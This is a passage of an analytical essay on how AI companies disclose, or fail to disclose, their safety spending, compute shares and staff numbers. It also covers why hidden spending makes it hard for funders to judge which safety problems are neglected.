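The announcement contains none of this. Staff knew something about how much the team used, but they could lose their shares by speaking out. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back the shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the agreements.

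A company could make a promise that outsiders can check, such as "at least five million chip-hours a year for these three teams, with an outside assessor to confirm the total". This promise would reveal little about the company's overall computing power, and people wouldn't have to argue about what it meant.

### Which companies say how many people work on safety

The Future of Life Institute has asked developers about their safety teams in three questionnaires. It asks for each team's name and purpose, and roughly how many full-time technical staff the team has, counting each person once.

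| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not take part | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | Did not take part | Left blank | Left blank |
| Meta | Did not take part | Did not take part | Named teams, no number |
| OpenAI | Described its work, no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| xAI | 4 | Left blank | Did not take part |
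| Z.ai | Confidential | 20 to 30 | More than 10 |

The two companies that have given a number for their safety staff don't count the same thing. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute's first questionnaire, xAI counted three people who did both long-term research and product work, such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards, and a fourth who worked only on product safety.

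The 20 to 30 safety staff listed for Z.ai in the Future of Life Institute's December edition included its post-training team. Post-training is the later stage of building a model, when developers make it more useful as well as safer, so some of these people probably spent much of their time on ordinary product work. In July 2026 Z.ai counted only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, so the lower number doesn't show that it cut its safety staff.

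Oddly, the only numbers come from companies with very small safety teams. OpenAI's answer in the Future of Life Institute's latest edition lists eight subteams and projects, ranging from dangerous capabilities to automated alignment research, so it probably has more safety staff than Z.ai. A large company might worry that its number would look small beside its total staff, or that it would have to explain any later decrease.

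### What companies say about computing power and money

Anthropic has published the best figure so far. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for developers to measure, including how they divide their computing power.

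News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni says that 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out itself went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that 12% of all research computing power went to AI-driven research. Soni is probably right, because Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6% to 12% for safety, depending on the type of research. But Ghaffary calls the work "safety monitoring", which sounds narrower than Soni's "safety work".

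The 6% may be too low, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure its total safety effort. The figure also covers only one week, 13 to 20 July, and safety's share would have been unusually low if Anthropic happened to be training a large model then.

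OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% can't be compared directly. OpenAI promised a share of all the computing power it had secured by a certain date, while Anthropic's figure is a share of the computing power it used for research in one week. Anthropic's figure is easier to check because the company plans to let its embedded assessors monitor measurements like this one.

Reuters reviewed a draft prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. Anthropic did tell investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff, and that its returns are unclear. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the public version plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety. One would expect this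 in a document for investors, who may see safety spending as a cost.

The filing does help with a rough estimate. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Much of that paid for running Claude for customers. If a third of it went to research, and safety got 6% of that third, then:

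$8.95 billion × ⅓ × 0.06 ≈ $180 million in six months

The third is a guess, and the calculation leaves out salaries. But even if the result is several times too high, one company's spending on computing power for safety would still be much larger than most publicly known grants. Anthropic plans to publish its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) every year, so the report would be a natural place for an annual figure.

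OpenAI's largest recent pledge has some of the same problems as its 20% pledge. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that grew out of the original OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". In March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, with AI resilience as a core focus. In its answer to the questionnaire, OpenAI says the AI resilience work includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. It doesn't divide the money between health and AI, so it's unclear how much of the first $1 billion will go to AI.

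### The funding and staff that outsiders can see

Grants are much easier to count, because funders usually announce the amount and the purpose. OpenAI said its $7.5 million grant helped make the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project one of the largest funds for independent alignment research. OpenAI has set aside another $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, and more than 1,000 people or groups applied. Google DeepMind and its philanthropic and government partners are offering up to $10 million for multi-agent safety.

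Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are less reliable. *Safety Research & Resources* repeats one estimate that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with around 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

One person made this estimate by finding 70 technical organisations and 45 others through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimating each one's staff from its website. For organisations that also worked on other subjects, this meant guessing what fraction of the staff to count. The same person's estimate for 2022 was 400 people, but some of the increase may come from a more complete list.

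The weakest entries are for the AI companies. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Together they make up about 15% of the technical total:

(40 + 30 + 15 + 5) ÷ 620 = 90 ÷ 620 ≈ 15%

The count of 15 people for OpenAI looks far too low. The Superalignment team alone had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and 15 people across eight subteams and projects would average fewer than two each. The list also leaves out xAI, Z.ai and several Chinese research groups.

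Other entries are too low or too high. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, thought perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the risks of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

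It is possible to get a rough idea of how large the total error could be. If only a quarter of the 489 non-technical staff really worked on AI safety, as at the Leverhulme Centre, the total would fall to about 740:

620 + (489 ÷ 4) ≈ 740

*Safety Research & Resources* cites a high estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including those at large companies and universities. If that means 3,000, it is about four times the low estimate. The true number is probably well above 1,100, because the list covers mainly organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and many researchers who do similar work have never used that label.

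The list is even less useful for a single risk. Only two entries, with 11 people in total, are categorised as "multi-agent alignment". But each organisation gets only one category, so a Google DeepMind researcher who works on how agents interact would count under miscellaneous technical research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* guesses that the worldwide total is at most fifty people, which could be right, but this list can't confirm it.

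### How hidden spending misleads funders

Suppose a foundation wants to support whichever of two equally important problems gets less money. Problem A has $10 million of visible funding and problem B has $40 million, so A looks neglected. The foundation knows that AI companies spend nothing on B, but it doesn't know how much they privately spend on A, which could be anything from nothing to $60 million.

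| | Problem A | Problem B | A's funding compared with B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies spend nothing on A | $10 million | $40 million | 0.25 times |
| Companies spend $30 million on A | $40 million | $40 million | Equal |
| Companies spend $60 million on A | $70 million | $40 million | 1.75 times |

A therefore has between 0.25 and 1.75 times as much money as B, so the foundation can't tell which problem is neglected. More careful research into grants wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the companies.

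The foundation only needs to know whether the companies spend more or less than $30 million on A, so they would not have to publish their exact budgets. Each company could tell a trusted body which broad range its spending falls into, and that body could publish the combined range without revealing any one company's plans.

A company's total safety budget, even if perfectly accurate, would be much less help to a funder choosing between A and B. Anthropic's 6% covers every kind of safety research, so it doesn't show whether the company spends a lot on multi-agent risks or nothing.

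The kind of safety work funded matters as well as the amount spent. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs advanced models and a great deal of computing power. If so, a foundation might sensibly fund theoretical work on a problem that companies already spend heavily on, because the companies' money may be going to other kinds of work on it.

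### Objections to publishing the figures

Much safety work also improves products, so it is hard to say how much of a budget is for safety. Suppose a company uses 6% of its research computing power mainly for safety, 14% for work that serves safety and capability equally, and 80% mainly for capability. It would report 6% under Anthropic's rule, but could report 20% under a rule that also counted the shared work, without changing anything it does. Companies could publish the shared work as a separate figure, so that readers could choose whether to include it.

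Staff numbers can also mislead. If a company moves its safety researchers into the teams that build its models, as OpenAI said it did, those researchers may have more influence on the product but become harder to count. Ranking companies by the size of their separate safety teams would penalise the company for what might be an improvement. Asking what share of their time staff spend on each problem would be fairer, although the answers would be less exact.

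Publishing safety budgets would also tempt companies to relabel existing work. A company could move its spam filters and customer-complaints team into the safety budget and announce that safety spending had doubled. The temptation would be strongest if governments or large customers rewarded high spending. A fixed definition of safety spending would help, as would an outside assessor who could check a sample of the projects. Requiring companies to break down their spending by problem would make relabelling more obvious, since spam filters would be hard to present as research on misaligned AI.

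Spending is not a reliable measure of how much useful safety work a company does. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the computing power the company had promised, but in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model helped to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage still held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

This is a good reason not to judge a company's safety by its budget, and a regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous should give test results much more weight. But the foundation choosing between A and B wants to know where more money is needed, which it can't learn from test results.
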